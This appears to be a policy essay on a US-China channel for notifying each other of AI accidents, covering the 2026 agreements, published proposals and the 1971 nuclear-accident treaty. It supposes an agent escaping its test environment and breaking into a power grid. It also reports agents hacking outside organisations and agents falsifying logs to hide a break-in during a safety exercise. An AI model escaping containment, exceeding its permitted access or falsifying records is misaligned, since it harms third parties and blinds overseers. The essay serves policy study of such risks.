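# Accident notification as the first step towards an AI hotline between states

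## What accident notification is, and what the United States and China have agreed

Accident notification is a promise by one government to quickly tell another about a serious accident on its side that could harm the other or be mistaken for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a promise about nuclear weapons in 1971. The United States and China have published no such promise about AI systems, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel that could carry these notifications.

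Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computer networks without a person approving each step. The agent escapes its test environment and, while looking for something its task requires, breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity company. The engineers there see a fast and capable intruder coming from servers in the United States. Their logs show what it did, but not whether anyone in Washington ordered it. The American company may know what happened within hours or may not have noticed yet, and the American government may know nothing, but Beijing has to decide what to do in the meantime.

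The case is invented, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article of 15 November 2026, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if a similar incident involved the United States and China, it is unclear how either would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has also warned that rivals who already distrust each other could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation.

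### A line, a duty and a limit

An AI hotline is a standing line between governments for urgent messages about AI systems. It can be a new line or an agreed use of an existing one. A notification duty is a binding or voluntary commitment to tell another state about a defined kind of accident. An accident is an event in which an AI system causes or risks serious harm that its government did not intend. Accidents include malfunctions and loss of control, where a system acts outside its operators' instructions and they cannot promptly stop it. "Incident" is a broader term that also covers misuse, theft and events whose cause is not yet known. In the example, the Chinese electricity company has had an incident, and only the American side can establish that it was an accident.

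Hotlines and notification duties are both confidence-building measures, steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons or technology.

A drafter has to distinguish between a communication line, a duty to report accidents and limits on the technology, which press coverage of "the AI hotline" tends to treat as one thing. With only a line, the American government could call Beijing about the runaway agent, but it could also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment without breaking any promise. A duty to report would remove that choice, at least on paper. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 but didn't add a duty to report nuclear accidents until 1971.

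Limits on the technology, such as a ban on letting machines decide to use force or on testing agents with hacking tools on open networks, might make some accidents rarer or less dangerous. They would not require either government to tell the other when an accident happened. Limits are also much harder to agree on than notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP before the November summit that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

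### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The United States and China recognised in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first official dialogue, which dealt with military uses of AI. Sandia National Laboratories, in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), judged the outcomes modest. Part of the problem was the choice of delegates, who were mismatched according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

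In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limits one use of AI, but it set up no hotline and required neither country to report anything. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the 2026 dialogue, still counts it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without an official dialogue. Anyone designing a hotline that must work at any hour for years should consider how easily this channel lapsed.

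Talks resumed at the presidential level when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI. The official notice, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention accidents or a channel. However, Chinese scholars were already discussing the idea of a channel for accidents. The newsletter aisafetychina reported that one scholar thought a sweeping framework unrealistic, warned that a malfunctioning system could look like a deliberate attack, and proposed narrow steps that included communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents.

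Expectations for the first session were low. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought the two sides might agree on definitions of a few basic terms, such as "frontier model" (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

### The September 2026 agreement

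The proposal for notification came up when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026. *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, a report in the Singaporean Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao, says they discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of major AI incidents that rise to the level of national security. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relays the Russian broadcaster RT, attributes the proposal to Bessent and says it arose from concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure.

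Bessent and He lead their countries' economic and trade talks, and they handled AI as part of those talks. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry counted the AI consensus among the results of the trade consultations of 20 to 23 September and announced that the two men had already held the first session of the dialogue. The AI dialogue is therefore tied to a body that deals mainly with tariffs, which gives it the senior attention that the Geneva talks lacked but may also expose it to the next trade quarrel.

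Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own account of the outcome. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China released an eight-point consensus on 26 September, and the seventh point covers AI. CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) has the Chinese wording. The table compares the White House's phrases, as Berkowitz (2026) reported them in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, with the Chinese ones.

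| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry, in English | Chinese text, with a literal translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology | "super intelligence" or "SI" | "AI" | 人工智能, artificial intelligence |
| The forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话, China-US AI dialogue |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" | 人工智能相关风险和惠益, AI-related risks and benefits |
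| Next session | by November | in November | 今年11月, November this year |
| The channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | 人工智能事件的沟通渠道, communication channel for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese texts match closely except in what they call the technology, and that difference could cause trouble. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" from now on. The Chinese foreign ministry has not confirmed this. In a statement carried in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, it said it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, but its own texts kept "AI". In ordinary technical use, superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability, so a lawyer could argue that an "SI incident" excludes a mediocre agent that accidentally gets into a power company's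 systems. The White House plainly uses SI as another word for AI, and on that reading both texts cover the same technology. A notification text would need to state whether the two terms mean the same thing.

The Chinese text uses *shijian* (事件), a neutral word for an event or incident, rather than *shigu* (事故), which means an accident. Both governments therefore chose the broader term, and the incident channel is in principle open to thefts and attacks by third parties as well as malfunctions. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses an even looser phrase, "AI-related incidents".

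Lianhe Zaobao's account of the New York meeting describes the channel's purpose as *tongbao* (通报), notifying. The text from the summit uses *goutong* (沟通), communicating, and the English versions also have "communication". The negotiators may have weakened the proposal within the week, or "notification" may only ever have been the reporters' word. Either way, the two governments announced a channel, but neither text commits them to using it.

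Trump played the matter down. On 26 September he ruled out integrating American AI development with China's, saying the United States was far ahead. According to VietNamNet, he added that AI had taken up little of his time with Xi and that most of it went to the new name. Two days later in Beijing, a foreign journalist asked whether such a narrow mechanism was closer to the American approach than to China's broad, multilateral one. Guo Jiakun answered, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, that China still wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and is also willing to talk to Washington directly.

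The Chinese statement ended with a separate military item, an agreement between the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the one-page statement as light on details.

### November 2026

The defence track met first, on 2 and 3 November, when the two militaries held the fourth meeting of their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group in Washington. They discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and how to avoid miscalculation. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) gives the Chinese defence ministry's summary, which mentions neither AI nor a signature on the memorandum. An AI agent inside a power grid would concern both this group and the one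 that Bessent and He lead, but no public text connects the two groups.

Bessent came closest to describing a duty in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the coming dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, and he described the agreed channel as a direct one for alerting each other to serious incidents. "Alerting" is stronger than "communication", but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports his position as being that either side should be *able* to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, which is weaker than requiring it to send them.

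Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to the Xinhua account relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of working together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. In a CNBC interview that made the news the next day, Bessent described an agreement that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first part is broader than the second, since most military decisions are not major actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after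 the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Trump announced on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed to some "joint guardrails", and he told a reporter that both wanted moderate regulations for safety (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He did not specify the guardrails, and in September he had been reluctant to add any. The Shenzhen understanding, like the Lima statement, limits how armed forces use AI. The reports by Reuters, VOA and Frudd contain nothing about progress on the incident channel.

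That left the dialogue between Bessent and He. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it for that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November. No account of the session had emerged by 5 December, so it is uncertain whether it took place. The leaders' next opportunity to meet is the G20 summit near Miami, which TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

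### What no public text defines

The missing parts are easiest to see with the runaway agent back in the Chinese electricity company.

Washington would first need to know whether the event qualifies. A notification duty needs a trigger, a written test for which events a government must report, and no public text contains one. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund and commented on the agreement for AFP, asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and the published wording would fit all three.

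If the American government decides that an event qualifies, someone has to send a notice reporting it, and someone in Beijing has to receive that notice. The office that does this work at any hour is called the contact point, and neither government has named one. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but that does not mean the Treasury would be the American contact point.

There is no deadline either. Bessent spoke of "prompt" notification, which could mean an hour after the company discovers the break-in or a week after the government finishes its own inquiry.

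By early October, the state-linked Chinese outlet Yuyuan Tantian had set out much the same list of open points in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: which events to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens when a side fails to report. The outlet also wants the mechanism to go beyond a verbal arrangement. It cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators, who blamed the shortage of time in September and expected the November session to take up specifics. So some in China want a real duty to report, or at least want to be seen asking for one.

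That list still leaves out the reply. If an American notice reached Beijing while the engineers were still trying to expel the agent, nothing in the public texts would require the Chinese government to confirm receipt, ask its questions over the same channel, or wait for an answer before retaliating.

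## Why proposals begin with notification and not with limits on AI

Before filling those gaps, a drafter has to decide how much to include in the first agreement. A limit on testing might have kept the runaway agent out of the Chinese electricity company, which would have been better than a message sent afterwards. Most published proposals still put notification first or near the top of the list. The reasons given are that only the government on whose side the accident happened can say that nobody ordered it, that it gives up little by saying so, and that both countries lose from a mistaken reprisal. Neither country has to admit inspectors, and the disputes over chips and the pace of AI development can wait. Each of these reasons needs some qualification.

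### What only the sender can say

The Chinese engineers can't tell from their logs, however good, whether an American official wanted the intruder there. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described the same problem for military machines in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, that country may not know whether the shot was a signal from the other side's leaders or an accident. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, expect the two to become harder to tell apart as systems become more autonomous and opaque.

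The missing fact is on the sender's side, but that side includes both a government and a company. The American government knows at once that it ordered nothing, but only the company knows what its agent was supposed to be doing, and the company may be wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A government that passed on those logs would have misinformed the other side in good faith. Early notices will probably contain little more than a denial. An attacker would send the same denial, so the receiver still has to decide how far to believe it.

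The argument for notification also covers fewer cases than a hotline would. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) describes a scenario in which China learns that a system trained by a leading laboratory in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might have minutes to act together, and a line between them would help. But a duty to report one's own accidents would not apply, because neither government had the accident and so neither has private knowledge to share.

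### What it costs to tell

A notice about the runaway agent must report that a test went wrong, when it happened and which systems the agent may reach. It need not include the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or explain how the company trained it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh's provisional design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would limit the channel to factual, technical information about incidents. The paper describes the channel as one of the least demanding tools either government has for managing AI risk.

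The best reason for putting notification ahead of limits is that an honest state loses less if its rival cheats on notification. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a country that cuts its military AI programmes because it believes its rival is following a code of conduct is exposed if the rival isn't. They think democracies run this risk more than others because they are more likely to comply with what they sign. Under a notification duty, the honest side has told its rival about some accidents and received no warnings in return, but it still has all the models, chips and engineers it had before.

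Notification still carries some risk, because a useful notice may reveal that a company has an agent able to escape a certain kind of containment, or which previously unknown software flaw the agent exploited. Intelligence services in both countries would search every notice for clues about the other's most advanced models. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that the durability of an incident channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

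### Whether the interests are symmetric

If China retaliates for an American AI accident, the United States suffers an attack it did not deliberately provoke, and China has started a fight over a software failure. Both governments would rather avoid that, whatever they think of each other. Notification doesn't have to benefit them equally to make sense, but it does have to benefit both, even though the United States is ahead in AI.

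The best-known escapes of 2026 involved American models. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that internal models had hacked outside organisations. If that pattern continues, most of the early notices would go from Washington to Beijing. The notices would help protect the United States, though an American critic could object that it would do the disclosing while China collected the information. In the example, Beijing might attack American networks in reprisal, so the country with the most powerful agents has the most accidents to explain and the most to gain when an explanation prevents a reprisal.

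China has its own reasons to want the notices. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, supposes that the Communist Party believes it controls its own laboratories and worries more that an American one will rush out a model under commercial pressure. The think tank infers this from the party's interest in its own survival and offers no direct evidence, but Beijing's public actions are consistent with it. Karson and Koh note that Xi has repeatedly called for risk warning and emergency response systems and has singled out "technological loss of control". China's 2025 national emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

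China has asked for concessions in return for joining earlier bilateral mechanisms. Karson and Koh think the strongest protection against a repeat is for both governments to see roughly equal risk, because then neither can demand concessions for taking part. In September the United States was visibly the side asking for a mechanism. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports that Xinhua called the New York talks frank and constructive and announced no agreement on the mechanism. The two governments agreed on a channel within the week, and neither public text shows a concession made in return.

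A duty to report accidents involving a country's own AI systems would produce reports about American closed models more often than about Chinese open ones, and American negotiators are likely to notice. Chinese companies release most of their strong models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Bessent told Axios that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, though this is only an American official's view of what Beijing knew. If someone in a third country runs a Chinese open model and it breaks into an American hospital's network, Beijing may never learn of it and so have nothing to report. OpenAI runs its agents on its own servers, so it can at least find out if one of them does this.

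The gap between the United States and China in AI hurts proposals for limits much more than proposals for notification. Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks China may see proposed limits as a covert way to contain its rise. Kimmel considers nuclear weapons the closest parallel to AI, and there China appears to be racing for parity rather than negotiating controls while behind. A cap on AI agreed today would fix China in second place. Trump has the opposite worry and has resisted calls to slow AI development because he says that would help China catch up, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Either fear is enough to block a limit. Notification would not slow either country's development or change which one is ahead.

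### Starting without inspectors

A limit on AI is of little use to a government that can't check whether the other side is keeping to it. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory body, judged in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that nobody had the technical means to verify arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and recommended that the government develop ways to do so. Horowitz and Scharre explain that verification is difficult because an outsider can watch what a machine does but can't see the program that controls it.

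A state can partly verify the accident notices it receives. When an accident reaches its networks, it has its own evidence to compare with the notice. It can't see accidents that the other side hides and that never cross the border, but those are also the least likely to provoke a reprisal.

Kimmel cites a 2015 agreement between China and the United States as an example of a promise that nobody could enforce. During Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give their companies a competitive advantage. The agreement was short-lived, in part because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A duty to report only unintended events would invite the same dispute over intent. It is safer to make the duty depend on what happened and let the sender state its intentions in the notice.

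Notification can begin without foreign inspectors, but it still requires some domestic oversight, because a government can only report what it knows. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh accept that such reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would begin anyway, because setting up a channel takes time and waiting for mature domestic systems could take too long.

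### Chips, pace and the agenda

The American side kept chips out of the proposal from the start, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed that export controls were not part of the AI talks. Leaving export controls out had been standard advice for years. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after the November 2023 summit, warned that any attempt to settle them in such a forum would be a nonstarter, and gave the same warning about American complaints over Chinese domestic surveillance.

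Trump and Xi disagree on how to handle AI. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke of managing AI and always keeping it under human control. A duty to report accidents is compatible with both statements, whereas Xi's could be a basis for limits on AI but Trump's hardly could.

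Chips can affect the talks even when they are off the agenda. Xiao describes how, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, Washington debated whether Chinese firms had copied capabilities from American models. Bessent floated sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. Xiao asks Washington only to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, not to lift its existing controls. Even that is a lot to ask of an administration that uses such measures as trade leverage. Even if the drafter keeps export controls out of the text, calls on the line may still go unanswered for a month after the next export rule.

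### What each proposal would require

The oldest of the proposals is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Ruhl credits it to the NSCAI, but Horowitz and Scharre probably proposed it first. They published their version on 12 January 2021, and the NSCAI's own summary of its chapter on autonomous weapons doesn't name such an agreement, though it suggests a dialogue with China that might lead to confidence-building measures. The order is not certain, because the NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) also dates from January.

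Their agreement would mainly govern conduct. Modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, it would set rules for autonomous ships and aircraft that meet in contested areas. Advance information about deployments and a hotline are optional. They offered the agreement for discussion and did not specifically advocate it. The version in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* puts more emphasis on sharing information, but that information still concerns military deployments, so neither version would cover a company's AI agent in a power grid.

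Ruhl's "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" of 2024 is named after the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. It covers civilian and military systems and would work over a new or existing line. Ruhl suggests that it could also require each side to announce major training runs and the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. He argues that the 1971 agreement also covered planned missile launches, and that when he proposed this, a 2023 presidential order already required American companies to warn their own government about such matters.

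These additions change what a government gives up and gains by joining. A government that reports an accident is explaining something that has already gone wrong. Announcing a training run reveals to a rival how large the next model will be and roughly when to expect it, which is information the leading country most wants to keep secret. It also can't be justified as a way to prevent a mistaken reprisal, since governments don't retaliate against training runs. A drafter who wants a minimal agreement can take Ruhl's hotline and accident clause and leave the rest for later.

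The 2026 IAPS design is the closest to a minimal proposal. In it, Karson and Koh propose a bilateral channel, because more parties bring more agendas. They would keep its scope narrow and hold routine exchanges between emergencies to keep it working. The channel would cover malfunction, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Attacks that clearly come from a state would be handled elsewhere. Civilian agencies would run the channel, because Karson and Koh think political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military institutions.

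The proposals also call the channel voluntary, meaning that it would impose no enforceable commitments. This makes it easy to accept but leaves unclear what the two governments would be promising. Joining might be voluntary while members are still expected to report their accidents, which would be a duty even if no court could enforce it. Or every notice might be optional, in which case the channel would only give the governments a way to communicate. The drafter has to specify which is meant.

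In September 2026 the same institute published a larger plan, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It proposes a standing body to establish notification procedures, agree on definitions, exchange information routinely and review incidents afterwards. The format comes from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in them. That lesson holds for keeping talks going, but Horowitz and Scharre observed in 2021 that naval and air incidents between the two countries had continued despite the agreement. The standing body would be responsible for defining an "incident", which the September texts leave open. It would also involve military subgroups,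 industry and several agencies, which would give either side more opportunities to stall.

| Proposal | Does it include notice of accidents? | What else it involves | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement (CNAS, 2021) | Only through an optional hotline | Rules of conduct, possibly advance information on deployments | Military |
| AI Incidents Measures Agreement (Ruhl, 2024) | Yes | Possibly notice of major training runs and new military systems | Civilian and military |
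| Incident channel (Karson and Koh, 2026) | Yes, voluntary | Routine contact to keep the line working | Run by civilian agencies |
| Standing dialogue (Godek and Elmgren, 2026) | Yes, as one of four functions | Shared definitions, regular exchanges, reviews after incidents | Civilian and military |

### Those who want more and those who expect less

The Center for American Progress also puts a line for urgent warnings, which it calls an "AI red phone", first among the five results the think tank wanted from the September talks. The other four lead towards "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing development of the most advanced models. The two governments would define what counts as a genuine security threat, set up a working group on pacing, agree to publish research on keeping AI under control, and have their presidents issue a joint statement. The reasoning is that safety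 research needs time and competition leaves less of it. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts at pacing.

A serious objection to stopping at notification is that a notice arrives after the failure and gives safety researchers no extra time. If an AI system escaped all control, telling Beijing promptly would help little. But this doesn't rule out notification as a first step, and the think tank itself starts with a hotline. Steps beyond notification have poor political prospects. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress saw some hope in this, since Chinese cooperation might change his mind. The September texts contain nothing on the pace of AI development.

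Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, also wants limits. Brookings quotes him as seeking agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also favours tighter export controls, handled separately, and Beijing would probably dislike that combination. By October, according to VOA, McGuire thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations would allow.

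Triolo's earlier idea, also quoted by Brookings, was a crisis mechanism with red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. A red line around cyber operations would rule out things both governments may want to keep doing, while admitting to an accident would require them to give up much less.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, consider both ideas too ambitious. They want technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without either side making its own precautions conditional on the other's. They add that the two sides could perhaps commit to contacting each other between meetings when something extraordinary or urgent happens. This would be the softest form of notification duty, so even people who reject negotiation altogether see room for one.

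Kimmel's small poll gives some reason to doubt that notification is the easiest thing to agree on. Seven former US officials with experience of official talks with China, and six participants in unofficial expert dialogues, rated twelve topics for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The leading topics on feasibility and value combined were chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls, non-state actors and nuclear risk. Kimmel doesn't name incident notification among the leaders. A poll of thirteen people, drawn mostly from one diplomat's contacts, can't settle much, but the former officials were the more pessimistic group, and they had taken part in these negotiations.

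Kimmel also reports hawks' complaints that both governments may want to be seen talking while doing nothing, and that long negotiations delay other measures. A short notification text is less vulnerable to these complaints than a broad dialogue because negotiators can finish it. War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises, confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems appeared likely to fail in a full-scale crisis. If the same is true of AI accidents, notification will help most early, before either side has put its forces on alert.

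### Chinese views on where to start

Xiao would begin with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. This first step is smaller than any of the American designs. Xiao would start small because in both countries much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, while the authority to handle a crisis is in government, and Xiao thinks both governments still have to build up their own capacity.

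Xiao would eventually like the two sides to communicate about more than accidents, including unexpected behaviour by frontier models and newly discovered AI vulnerabilities. A model can behave unexpectedly in a laboratory without harming anyone, and the other side would learn a good deal about the model from a report of it. The country with the most advanced models would have the most to reveal, so Washington will probably resist including these events.

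Chinese authors differ on whether to begin with civilian or military systems. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would start with less sensitive areas and not rush into substantive military talks. He hopes that work on shared risks could turn the two countries from competitors into "co-risk bearers". According to CNAS, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, argued in February 2020 for confidence-building measures that included military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as his example. The two governments have since announced a channel separate from their military talks, which fits Sun's approach.

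Much of the Chinese writing reflects a suspicion that safety talks are a way to hold China back. In a piece with colleagues, Xiao asks Washington to stop viewing every aspect of AI governance through "technological containment". Kimmel mentions an op-ed in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The distrust is older than the present talks. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) recounts conversations in which retired Chinese military leaders dismissed the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith way around multilateral negotiations on autonomous weapons. This is an American account, and it adds that American observers doubted China's sincerity in those negotiations just as much.

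Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions that would in effect apply to any American draft. The United States should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and first show that the rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress, which quotes the post, thinks the second condition is mostly met, because the US government has already restricted the release of some American models and several US states are investigating OpenAI.

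A clause limited to accident notification would be easier for Beijing to accept, because it has no bearing on who builds the better model and American companies would probably be the first to have an accident that qualifies. It would be harder to accept if Washington added advance notice of training runs or any mention of open weights, which Beijing would see as the containment it expects. Xiao conceded in September that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda of its own and had left many of the proposed items for the United States to shape. Until that changes, Beijing will view even a one-page American draft with some of the same suspicion.

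## How earlier agreements word the duty to notify

The best precedent for a one-page draft on AI accidents is the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. It is not much longer than a page, with nine articles, most of them a sentence or two long. Agreements from 1963, 1972, 1986 and 2007 show what a drafter could add and, in a few places, what to avoid.

### The 1963 line

The US-Soviet hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Until then, the Soviet embassy in Washington had given its telegrams to a messenger, and Ruhl quotes Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalling that the staff could only pray he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), archived by the Federation of American Scientists, has three short paragraphs and a technical annex. It requires each government to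 keep the line working continuously and to promptly give its leader any message from the other government's leader. The annex covers teleprinters, coding equipment, spare parts, a backup radio circuit and the language of the messages (each government writes in its own).

The memorandum describes the line as "for use in time of emergency" but does not define an emergency. According to FAS, the United States thought the link should generally be for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation. A government could have kept silent about a nuclear accident in 1963 without breaching the memorandum.

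The 1963 agreement has a rule on prompt delivery of messages, which the 1971, 1986 and 2007 agreements lack. The September 2026 texts on the AI incident channel require even less, since they don't oblige a government to pass an incoming message to anyone in particular. A drafter should copy the 1963 rule.

### The 1971 agreement, article by article

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) traces the agreement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Early in the talks, the two delegations found they were both worried about accidental war. They set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline. The governments signed the two resulting agreements on 30 September 1971, months before they agreed to any missile limits.

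Article 1 commits each side to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. Each government therefore sets its own standard, and the other has nothing to inspect.

The central article, Article 2, requires each side to notify the other "immediately in the event of an accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" if the incident involves "a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon" and could create a risk of nuclear war. A bomb falling from an aircraft would be accidental, and a launch by an officer without orders would be unauthorized. "Unexplained" is the most useful of the three words because it lets a government send a notice before it knows the cause, without admitting fault. The article also requires the side that owns the weapon to make every effort to disarm or destroy it. The duty to notify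 falls on both sides, so it seems to extend to an event that one of them notices but did not cause.

Article 3 requires each government to notify the other immediately if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that fears an attack therefore has to speak first. An AI version would require Beijing to tell Washington about the intruder in the electricity company, even if nobody in Washington had heard of it.

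Article 4 of the 1971 US-Soviet agreement requires each country to give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the direction of the other, but it sets no number of days. A later agreement between the two countries on launch notices, reproduced by Russian Life (2009), reaffirmed the 1971 obligations.

Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions, and "may" inform the other or ask it for information when "in its view" this would help avert nuclear war. Articles 2 and 3 do not include the words "in its view", so a lawyer could argue that whether an event "could create a risk" is a matter of fact and not of the sender's opinion. The argument would have little practical effect, because the agreement names nobody who could settle it.

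Article 6 of the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents directs urgent messages to the 1963 hotline and allows diplomatic channels for other messages. An AI agreement could do the same in one sentence. Ruhl lists two publicly known crisis lines between the United States and China, one between the capitals dating from 1998 and a military one dating from 2008.

The remaining articles provide for consultations "as mutually agreed", unlimited duration and entry into force on signature.

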